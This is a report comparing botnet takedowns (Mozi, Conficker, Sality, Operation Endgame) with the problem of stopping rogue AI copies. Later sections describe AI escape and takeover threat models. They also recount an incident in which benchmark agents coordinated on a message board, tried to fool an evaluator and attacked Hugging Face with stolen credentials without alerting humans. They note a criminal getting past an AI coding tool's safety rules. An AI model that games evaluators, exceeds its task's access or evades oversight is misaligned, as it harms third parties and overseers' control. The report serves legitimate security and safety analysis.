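Mozi infected home routers, digital cameras and similar devices through weak or default passwords. The Record reports that it has infected more than 1.5 million devices since researchers discovered it in 2019. The bots joined BitTorrent's distributed hash table, as KadNap's did later, and passed one another a settings file containing their tasks.

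Anyone could easily fake a Mozi node, so each bot accepted a settings file only if its signature was valid, according to *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT*, an analysis by the Chinese security research group 360 Netlab. The bot carried two public keys, one to check the encrypted file as it arrived and the other to check it again after decryption.

Chinese police arrested Mozi's creators in 2021, with technical help from 360 Netlab. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* predicted that nobody would update the botnet for a long time, but warned that the peer network would keep running and the remaining devices would keep infecting others. The arrests had removed the people who gave the orders but not the infected devices, so Mozi stayed active for about two more years.

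Mozi's activity then collapsed, in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On 27 September, analysts at the security company ESET found that somebody had sent the bots a signed settings file eight times, each time telling them to download and install an update, according to the company's research blog, WeLiveSecurity. The update stopped and replaced the original Mozi program, shut off remote login services and blocked access to several network ports. A later version contacted a remote server, probably so that the sender could count the devices.

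The update carried valid signatures made with Mozi's own secret keys, and its code closely resembled the original program. ESET thought the sender could be either the creators or Chinese police who had enlisted or forced the creators to help. The order in which activity dropped across countries suggested to ESET that someone had deliberately shut the botnet down one country at a time.

The valid signatures are strong evidence that the update didn't come from an outsider who merely understood the protocol. They don't show which of ESET's two suspects sent it, or rule out a third person who had obtained the keys. The arrests make police involvement plausible, but they don't explain why the police would have waited two years. ESET didn't see the server that hosted the update until 20 September, six weeks after the fall in India. We can therefore reasonably infer, but not confirm, that this update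 or an earlier copy caused the August collapse.

The update left the devices infected. The new program could do far less than the one it replaced, but it kept the same foothold, so it would still start up with the device. Even so, one signed file sent from a few rented servers did more to disrupt Mozi than the arrest of its creators had.

### Unity of command and what threatened it

Every bot in these botnets accepted orders from the same source, so the bots never had to agree with one another. Each bot checked an order's signature, or in Storm's case checked nothing, and carried out the order. Twenty machines or a million could therefore act together without any bot knowing what the others were doing.

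Outsiders could threaten an operator's control of the whole botnet where orders were unsigned, but operators often split their own botnets. Storm's move to a private network left about 5,000 machines behind. Sality's two versions used signing keys of different lengths, so no single signed order could work on both, and ZeroAccess consisted of seven separate networks. An operator could still send each network its own order, but he was then running several botnets instead of one.

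Delays in spreading orders divided bots for shorter periods. In the example of 8,000 relays, for an hour or more some bots follow the new order while others follow the old one. A computer that was switched off starts following the new order only when its owner turns it on again.

The signing key was the most serious weakness, because adding relays did not protect it. If an operator lost the key, or went to prison without passing it on, his bots would keep following their last orders, and nobody could give them new ones. If somebody else got a copy, that person could command every bot that trusted the key. Keeping extra copies made loss less likely but gave the police or a rival more chances to find one.

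## What happens after a takedown

Most operators are still free after a takedown and still have their signing key, software and customers, so they can try again. How long the takedown lasts depends on whether the operator can reach his old bots and, if he can't, on how quickly he can infect new ones.

The cases below are mostly central-server botnets that stole passwords or installed other criminals' malware. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a company's files and demand payment, used many of these botnets to get into networks. "Endgame" refers to Operation Endgame, a campaign that police forces in Europe and North America have run together since 2024.

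| Date | Target | What defenders did | Arrests or warrants announced | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Trickbot | Microsoft disabled most of its servers under a US court order | None | The operators quickly restored it |
| January 2021 | Emotet | Police in eight countries took over its servers and later removed it from the bots | Two arrests | Back in November 2021 |
| August 2023 | Qakbot | The FBI took over the botnet and deleted the malware from the bots | None | A small new campaign in December 2023 |
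| May 2024 | Endgame: Smokeloader, Trickbot, IcedID and others | Took down over 100 servers and took over 2,000 domains | Four arrests | Successor groups running by May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Endgame: DanaBot and others | Took down about 300 servers and 650 domains | 20 warrants | DanaBot back by November 2025 |
| November 2025 | Endgame: Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | Took down 1,025 servers | One arrest | None of the three was a target in the 2026 rounds |
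| June 2026 | Endgame: SocGholish, Amadey and StealC | Acted against 326 servers and 142 domains | None | StealC had 102 servers to lose in November |
| November 2026 | Endgame: Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC | Seized 235 servers and 257 domains | None | Too early to say |

### Botnets that rebuilt one another

Microsoft nearly eliminated Trickbot in 2020, according to TechTarget, but it was running again soon afterwards. Police went further against Emotet, using its own servers to send the bots an update that removed the malware in April 2021, so the operators had no old bots to recover. That November, researchers saw Trickbot rebuilding Emotet by installing a new version on machines that Trickbot already controlled.

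This is a good reason to attack several botnets at once, as Operation Endgame does. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) counts four arrests and over 100 servers in the May 2024 operation, and Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets* adds over 2,000 domains. Trickbot was again among the targets. Yet a year later the police were pursuing what Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* calls "successor groups that re-emerged after last year's takedowns". Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports 20 international arrest warrants from this second round, but a warrant does little to stop a suspect in a country that won't act on it. In November 2025, TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal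 gangs* noted that DanaBot had resurfaced.

StealC, a program that copies saved passwords from infected computers, shows that the number of seized servers is a poor measure of lasting damage. Police and companies hit it in June 2026. Its operators then moved partly to a "bulletproof" hosting company, which was shut down in late October, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that StealC lost another 102 servers in November. After being hit three times in five months, its operators must have lost money and customers, but they were still in business.

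Arrests have not increased with successive rounds of Operation Endgame. Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* reports that police announced none in June 2026, and Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026) reports that Europol's November statement announced none either. Arrests also don't guarantee that a botnet stays down, since Emotet came back after two. They seem to matter most when police catch the person who runs the botnet, as with Levashov and Kelihos.

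Servers seized in a takedown can help police find suspects later. Smokeloader's operator sold access to infected machines and kept a database of his customers. Police found the database in the 2024 round and used it to trace buyers, five of whom they detained and questioned. Because such a business depends on selling to other criminals, frightening its customers may harm it more than a week without servers.

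A takedown also can't undo password theft that has already happened. The Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* reports that the servers seized in June held more than 24 million logins from 384,000 computers. The police advise victims to change the password of every account they used on an infected machine.

### Conficker six years later

The Conficker Working Group cut most of the worm's bots off from their operators in early 2009, and the operators never reclaimed them. Conficker is therefore an unusually clear test of how fast people remove malware when no operator is replacing it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the rate of removal in 62 countries, using the group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014.

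Asghari and colleagues first had to account for changing IP addresses. A German internet customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so counting addresses over a week would have made Germany look far more infected than it was. They instead counted the unique addresses seen in each hour. This misses machines that don't contact the sinkhole in that hour, but it misses a similar share each time, so the trend is sound. They divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and removed sudden dips caused by sinkhole outages. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address.

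They then fitted a curve to each country. Infections first grew towards a ceiling, when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and afterwards fell by a fixed percentage each week:

bots(*t*) = *H* · e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

Here *H* is the number of bots at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak, and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009 per week, which is a decline of 37 per cent a year. At that rate a botnet takes a year and a half to halve and almost five years to shrink to a tenth. The number of bots fell by about 23 per cent a year in slow countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest.

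Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the operators had lost control, because the worm spread without them. Close to a million machines were still infected when the study appeared, though that figure is rough because the method suits rates better than totals. Infections were already declining in 2011 when the FBI and foreign police arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus sales.

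Several governments, including those of Germany, Japan and Australia, had backed national centres that collected sinkhole data, passed it to internet providers and helped customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues expected infections to fall faster in these countries but found no sign that they did. A test comparing countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

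This doesn't prove that the centres did nothing. Only a handful of countries had one, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's Conficker response came before it opened in 2010. In the Netherlands, infections fell faster at the consumer internet providers than in other networks, which is consistent with a working programme. But the centres clearly didn't produce the large improvement their supporters had hoped for.

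Other factors mattered more. A country's level of computer development and its rate of software piracy together explained 78 per cent of the variation in how badly Conficker hit it at the peak, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often switch off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable Windows. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and removal tools are among the strongest measures available, and that pirated copies should receive them too.

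### Why isolated machines stay infected

After a bot is cut off from its controllers, the infected computer's owner usually has no reason to remove it, because the computer still works. The Conficker worm had also switched off Windows updates and many antivirus programs. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were replacing their computers later than the average user of those versions.

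Helping infected customers costs internet providers money, and a sinkholed botnet looks harmless. Two North American providers that notified customers anyway told Asghari and colleagues that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon infected again. Both providers had comparatively few infections, so the warnings may have been worth sending.

Machines that stay infected after a takedown are not harmless, because whatever let one program in will often let in another. Late in 2014 Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of Conficker logs with the GameOver Zeus sinkhole and found that 15 per cent of the GameOver Zeus addresses were also in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6 per cent when they compared the logs day by day, which reduces the chance that two customers had used the same address. Even 6 per cent is far more than chance would produce for two rare infections.

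The other danger is that the operator's channel reopens, as Conficker's briefly did in March 2009. A bot that has been silent for three years will still carry out commands if someone lets a domain registration lapse and the operator takes over the domain. Emotet's return in 2021 shows that new commands can also arrive through a different botnet on the same machine.

Mozi, a botnet of routers and cameras, was still infecting devices in 2025, two years after somebody disabled it with a signed update. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day that year. Other researchers had measured about 17,000 in 2022. The methods differed, but the collapse of August 2023 was evidently either temporary or less complete than it looked. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, so the total stays steady because devices constantly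 infect one another. The bots still share and follow about five old settings files. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new files, which suggests that nobody is running the botnet now. They warn that the operators could revive it, though doing so would require the signing keys.

The 83 devices that stayed online throughout the measurements made up 0.02 per cent of the network, but 71 per cent of the other bots listed at least one of them as a peer at some time. Cleaning those devices might disrupt the network more than cleaning thousands picked at random, though nobody has tried it.

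### What defenders pay

A joint takedown takes far longer to arrange than to carry out. A German court can't seize a server in Canada, so every country involved needs its own legal basis, and an early seizure in one country warns the operators in the others. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, has supported Operation Endgame since 2022, two years before the first raids. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes how the agency brought the authorities together to plan the June 2026 action and set up a communication channel for the week of the action.

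Private companies have to be ready at the same time. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* lists, among others, eight security companies and the Registrar of Last Resort, a non-profit that takes custody of malicious domain names. Microsoft brought its own civil suit, and Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) reports that the company used an American law against organised crime to treat Amadey and StealC as one conspiracy. Microsoft cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 computers. In two weeks of May, it had linked the two programs to more than 140,000, about eight times as many.

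Broader campaigns need even more countries. Interpol's Synergia III involved 72 countries over seven months and led to 94 arrests and the seizure of 212 servers, according to LeMagIT's *Botnets* (2026). Many of its targets were fraud sites and romance scams, so its arrest figures can't be compared directly with Endgame's.

After a takedown, somebody has to keep the sinkhole running. By January 2013 Conficker's bots were generating about half a gigabyte of logs an hour, and at one point the sinkhole was down for several weeks. Asghari and colleagues suggest that anti-botnet programmes should help pay for sinkholes over the long term, because internet providers can't act on the data unless someone collects it.

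Sality is at the start of this process. If its 15,000 infected machines disappear at Conficker's median rate, around 1,400 will still be contacting the sinkholes in 2031. The decline could be slower, because Sality also spreads without its operator. According to CrowdStrike, quoted by TechCentral.ie, infections "regenerated continuously" with no effort on his part.

### Commands to other people's machines

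Voluntary clean-up is slow, so defenders are tempted to do it themselves. How far they may go is a legal and ethical question. Pointing a domain name at a sinkhole changes nothing on the victim's computer. The Sality operation altered the bots' peer lists but left the clean-up to internet providers and national response teams, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). In the Emotet and Qakbot cases, police ran code on victims' machines to remove the malware.

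SocGholish malware spread through hacked websites that showed visitors a fake browser update. In June 2026, Dutch police removed its code from 14,971 of these sites, including those of restaurants and garages, and informed the owners.

The case for this is strong when the malware is harming third parties. A restaurant's hacked website was infecting its customers, and waiting for 14,971 owners to answer an email would have led to more victims. The Conficker study strengthens the case because it suggests most owners won't act for years.

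One objection to removing malware remotely, which the Storm researchers also raised, is that the removal tool can fail on a machine whose owner never agreed to its use. If the police who sent it are in another country, it is unclear whom the owner could sue. Another objection is that if the FBI may delete files from a computer in France because a judge in California agreed, other governments can claim the same right, and they may define malware differently.

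The least troubling cases had a court's approval, a narrow purpose and a tool that only removed one program. Changing a peer list is even less intrusive, but it leaves the machine infected and the owner with whatever risk remains. Defenders who choose this method are deciding for the owner that the malware can stay.

### Six minutes

Defenders still have to do a lot of work, while one part of the operator's work, replacing a command server, is getting easier. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the research team of the security company Trend Micro, examines more than 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Google's Gemini CLI, an AI tool that writes code and runs commands. The logs cover a month from 19 March 2026 and are part of a wider case that TrendAI calls Patriot Bait. The criminal controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. When security products began to block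 his connection to them, he told the tool to move his command server, and a new one was running six minutes later.

The six minutes cover only the server, and the bots took longer to reconnect. None had connected when he came back from a break an hour and a half later, and the tool took most of another hour to find the fault. All eight were back two hours and 40 minutes after he started. He was also moving by choice, while he still controlled the old server and the route his bots used to find it. An operator whose domain names and servers had just been seized would have controlled neither.

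TrendAI found that the tool produced 89 per cent of the text in the logs and did all the coding. He had got round its safety rules for much of this work, but it refused to build a program that would spread by itself. When it kept refusing a request, he generally gave up and did something else. TrendAI says that takedowns still work but have less effect if criminals can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

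How much operators lose in a takedown depends on what the defenders seize. Suppose an operator needs three days to set up a new server and 60 days to infect enough new machines. If defenders take both his server and his bots, a tool that sets up a server in an hour saves him about three days out of 63. If they take only the server, and his bots can find the next one by themselves, the tool cuts his outage from three days to an hour. Seizing only the server was already a weak measure. Aisuru's operators were replacing lost servers quickly without, as far as anyone knows, much help from AI.

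Easy rebuilding therefore makes it more important to seize the route by which bots find their operator, and to keep control of it. It doesn't reduce the value of seizing a customer database or arresting someone. It is harder to tell whether AI tools will also shorten the 60 days. The man in the logs used his AI tools to guess passwords for website accounts, with a few successes, but one operator with eight machines is weak evidence about botnets of a million.

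Faster rebuilding could also remove the traces that defenders rely on. LapDogs, a network of hacked routers that Chinese state hackers use to hide where their attacks come from, was running on new servers within a month of its old ones going offline in the summer of 2026. Two security firms had exposed it, but police had not seized anything. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) reports that Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu of Dakota State University found the new servers because the operators had reused a file name. TrendAI expects such clues to last less long when a tool can rewrite everything on request, and advises defenders to look for behaviour that stays the same, such as programs that make outside connections at fixed intervals.

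Defenders have the same kind of tools. Microsoft says that AI cut parts of its analysis of Amadey and StealC from hours or days to minutes and helped show that the two shared servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*. This is plausible, but Microsoft is describing its own product. Analysis was also only part of the work. The overall pace still depended on warrants, registries and prosecutors in several countries, and the next police action against StealC came almost five months later.

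## Rogue AI copies compared with botnets

The criminal in TrendAI's logs gave the orders, and the AI tool carried them out. Writers on AI risk also consider a case with no human in charge, in which an AI model escapes its developer's control and keeps running on other people's machines. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run as many copies as their hardware will hold.

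In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, written in 2024 for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes asked whether rogue AI agents could earn money, get hardware and escape a shutdown. AI agents work through long tasks by choosing their own steps and using tools such as a web browser. They found no decisive barrier. In one story in the forum post *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a model breaks into smaller data centres or huge botnets and runs thousands of copies of itself there.

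### The argument from malware

Other forum posts cite malware as evidence that a capable AI would be hard to shut down. In *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer points out that nobody has ever got rid of malware by pulling a plug, and expects a capable AI to switch to another service whenever it loses one or talk somebody into restarting it. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who invites doubters to try turning off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network.

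The botnet record supports the claim that rogue AI copies would be hard to remove everywhere. Conficker was still on close to a million machines six years after its operators lost control of it, and Mozi was still infecting routers in 2025. But by then nobody was commanding those machines. Defenders stopped GameOver Zeus and Sality from working as botnets by cutting off their operators, without cleaning the infected machines. Most malware can't be removed everywhere, but it doesn't follow that it can't be stopped.

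That distinction may matter much less for AI copies. A Sality bot without orders can't decide to do anything new, but an AI copy that loses touch with the others still has the whole model and can choose its next step for as long as it has hardware to run on. On this point the comparison with viruses understates the problem, provided the copies are capable enough to get by alone.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-play in Washington in which its writer took part. The players shut the AI down internationally, but locking everything down took them a few months. By then a very capable model was running on a few scattered computers, and the players concluded that they had lost, since most of them agreed that a superintelligence would probably find a way to expand again. Their conclusion reflects what informed people expect. The months of delay are more believable, because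 Kelihos's operators needed only about a week to abandon one version of their botnet for the next.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise four times at RAND, an American research institute, and describe it in *Infinite Potential*. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and finding out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Even human operators are hard to identify, and officials still haven't named the people behind the Sality botnet.

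### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by one of the RAND group, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world. It considers nuclear explosions in space that would disable electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer doubts that the explosions are viable, because covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, buildings would protect much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

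The internet shutdown comes closest to a botnet takedown, because it targets the copies' ability to spread and coordinate. Vermeer sees three ways to attempt it. The largest carriers could withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably foreign. Switching off the top level of the domain name system would be easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run it have their headquarters in the United States. Lookups would then stop working over about a day, as stored copies of the records expired. But an AI might not need domain names, and Sality's bots found their peers without them for 18 years. The third way is to disconnect the more than 1,000 buildings where networks meet. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest 10 or 20, along with key undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic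 without stopping it.

In each case Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet. Past takedowns show how much defenders rely on it. CrowdStrike reached Sality's bots through the bots' own network, and a sinkhole can list infected machines only while they can still connect to it. A shutdown would cut the copies off from one another, but it would also take away the defenders' best way of finding them.

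Vermeer's AI tools would either spread by themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or find the rogue AI and delete it. He calls them speculative and warns that they could themselves get out of control. The Emotet and Qakbot clean-ups raised the question of whether to run code on machines without their owners' consent, and these tools would raise it on a far larger scale.

His pessimism applies to an extreme case. He assumes an AI that threatens humanity, has spread or will soon spread worldwide, and can keep going without human maintainers. He was looking for options with global reach, so he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he expects these to be an important part of any real response.

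### 1,200 agents and a message board

Nobody has publicly documented a population of AI copies living on hijacked machines. The nearest observed case happened inside OpenAI, which on 7 July 2026 restarted a series of tests with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to the benchmark's creators, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into with the flaw provided.

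About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the text that each model wrote to itself as it worked.

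The first message on the main board, posted late on 8 July, was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They didn't use this method, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

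OpenAI had set up no such check, and the computed flags would have passed. Much of the board's work over the following days therefore went into trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

The investigators could not read everything, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. They found that it often took the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from passages it marks, nothing important to its conclusions was removed, but a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*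 called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access American air-crash investigators get.

### What the board did as a command channel

Unlike a botnet's command channel, the board mostly carried information between equals. METR sorted the messages by content and counted 37,386 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results and 3,810 that coordinated work. About 5 per cent of the messages METR could classify were about coordination.

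Coordinators still emerged. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent then sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received a task that traced back to it. Other agents ran the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, splitting it into lanes and assigning agents to them.

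Botnet operators never had to bargain with their bots, but the agents' coordinators had to persuade, because nothing obliged an agent to accept an assignment. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it that its own chance of a good score was already gone and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have given in. A different agent, which had invented one kind of experiment, deleted its own version minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the benefit didn't justify the risk to its own task.

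The agents also developed working rules. They marked a message HOLD to ask others not to touch something and VETO to block a proposal, and shared files had owners. When one owner went silent while a shared file was missing, a teammate waited, announced a countdown, restored the file when nobody objected, and got thanks when the owner came back. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent. In a third case, an agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

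Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing messages, and at least 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Each signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but unlike a botnet operator's signature, it did not give the sender the right to command. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

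### Why some agents stayed out

Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 took part in the attack, and almost certainly few of the other 500 refused. METR found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined it, so at most about 50 had the opportunity and didn't take it. Most of the 500 that didn't join had probably stopped running before the attack started.

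A few agents kept to their own tasks. One of them noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and stayed out on principle. A reader in the LessWrong thread asked for the name of the agent that stayed out so that people could honour it.

Others limited what they would do. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person.

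Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that such scruples rarely made much difference. One agent added that the task was impossible and that the others were attacking anyway, and carried on. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some treated the board itself as the authority to report to.

A rogue AI operation could lose copies because they refuse orders. No botnet operator has had to plan for this, since a bot can't refuse an order that passes its checks. In this incident, refusals hardly hindered the attackers.

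### How close this is to dispersed copies

The agents shared several problems with a dispersed population. They were many instances of nearly the same model, had no agreed leader, and had to find one another in a system that others also used.

But they didn't have to keep themselves running. OpenAI paid for the hardware, maintained it and could switch it off. They had not copied their weights anywhere, and METR describes them as working on their benchmark tasks throughout. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process killed them. Activity on the board then fell sharply. A defender couldn't stop copies that way if they were running on machines in thirty countries.

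The incident also resembles a botnet less than one might expect from the numbers, because the agents never had to deal with slow or hostile connections. All of them could read the same board, usually within moments of a posting, whereas an order in Sality's network took an hour or more to reach the bots. The July agents are therefore good evidence about how copies of a model behave when they can communicate, but weak evidence about whether copies could survive in the wild.

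### Hardware instead of servers

A botnet operator who loses a server can rent another, and his bots will run on almost any device. A large AI model needs much more hardware. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, needs at least 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory to run, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Cheap TV boxes like those in the Kimwolf botnet might have two gigabytes each, so 500 of them could just about hold the weights. But they would have to pass intermediate results to one another over home connections for every word, which would make the model too slow to be useful.

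Running the model is expensive too. METR used $400,000 in credits on GPT-5.6 Sol over six days, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, the roughly $150,000 that CrowdStrike traced to Sality's clipboard thefts over eight years would have lasted just over two days. The comparison is rough, because METR's analysis was an unusually heavy job and copies on stolen hardware would pay nothing. But the hardware's owner would be paying, and would be more likely to notice losing the use of a rack of data-centre chips than a family would be to notice a slow router.

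This limit depends on how large a model has to be before it is dangerous. A model with 20 billion weights, stored the same way, takes up 20 gigabytes. That fits on one expensive gaming card, and many people own such cards. Models of a given size have also become more capable every year. If small ones became good enough to maintain themselves, defenders would lose most of the advantage they get from scarce hardware.

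When rogue AI copies need scarce hardware, the closest precedent is Rustock, whose servers Microsoft located before seizing them all on one day. Defenders would likewise need to locate every copy of a large model before acting, and they would need help from whoever controlled each building. Missing one copy would be worse than missing a botnet server, which doesn't contain the operator or, usually, his signing key. A surviving copy is more like an operator who is still free, since it has everything it needs to start again except more hardware.

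Many agents query a model on a company's servers instead of carrying their own copy, as the criminal's tool did with Gemini. The company can close the account, so such an agent has a single point of failure, as the botnets hosted at McColo did.

### Joining under a false name

The July board was even more open to outsiders than Sality's network. Agents joined by finding it and posting, and METR quotes one that noted in its reasoning that another agent could be impersonating someone. METR reports no attempt by OpenAI to post on the board undercover, so nobody knows how the agents would have reacted to planted messages.

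The agents' own mistakes give some idea of how well they could catch false claims. The machines they ran on sometimes restarted without warning, and agents tried to predict when. One predicted a wave of restarts that never came, and got others to hurry their experiments. Another made a similar forecast, which its peers quickly disproved. Sality's bots could judge a peer only by whether it answered properly, while the agents could test what a message claimed. They did worst with claims they couldn't test. Their false belief about the scorer lasted the whole period, probably because an agent could learn the truth only by submitting its work, and by then it was too late to tell the others.

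Shared weights don't solve the problem of impostors either. The developer has the weights too, and can run a genuine copy under supervision. That copy could answer questions that only a real copy could answer. Botnet researchers had to take bots apart for years to imitate them that well.

### No key and no commander

A botnet has a signing key that defenders can capture and an operator who can be arrested, but copies of an AI with no appointed leader have neither.

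They also have no way to settle disagreements. On the board, authority went to whoever posted the most useful work, and several agents could claim it at once. The biggest early coordinator complained in its reasoning about too many duplicate efforts. When agents ignored a HOLD, the others could only object.

METR's data don't show how much the coordinators mattered. Activity on Hugging Face collapsed after they stopped, but hundreds of ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. If copies did settle on one leader with one key, they would be as unified as a botnet but would also depend on a single point of control.

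### Methods that change

Sality's operator could not update his bots, and GameOver Zeus's operators took nearly two weeks to respond to the 2012 attack. On 13 July, an agent on the board reported the accidental impersonation at about 07:00. By about 08:00, another agent was checking the first signed messages.

Changing a botnet's protocol also tends to split the botnet, as Storm's move to a private network did. Changes disrupted the agents less because they could read each other's notes. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own. It tried to write to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague hadn't made one yet, so it posted on the main board as before. Hours later other agents began copying the idea.

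A takedown that relied on one flaw in how copies communicate would therefore be unlikely to hold for 18 years, and might fail within a day. Still, copies can repair only the weaknesses they notice, and the underlying model stays the same even as their methods change. A developer with the weights can test the model in many situations and learn how its copies tend to react. METR could not do this with the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

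### Acting alike without orders

Bots that lose their operator keep following their last orders. Copies of an AI can respond to a new situation, and if they are alike enough, they may respond in the same way without communicating.

METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and listed the reasons that appeared in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have several.

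| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For only a quarter of the agents, at least part of the reason for joining was that another agent had assigned them or that the work was already divided up. Most learned from the board that a way in existed and reached the same conclusion about what it could be used for. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

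What happened to an earlier board supports the same conclusion. On 6 July, before restarting the tests, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system that held that board, which it says erased every message. New agents started running on 7 July, and by late afternoon on 8 July some of them were leaving messages for each other again. The agent that set up the main board a few hours later didn't know that another already existed. A botnet, by contrast, can't devise a new channel after defenders destroy the one it uses.

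However, the agents all had the same kind of problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simple: a system that tries very hard to complete its task will find it useful to communicate and to influence the evaluator. On that view, the agents acted alike because thousands of them were stuck on impossible tasks and expected the same scorer. Copies scattered over many machines, with different local problems, would have less in common.

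### Does dispersal cost an AI its coordination?

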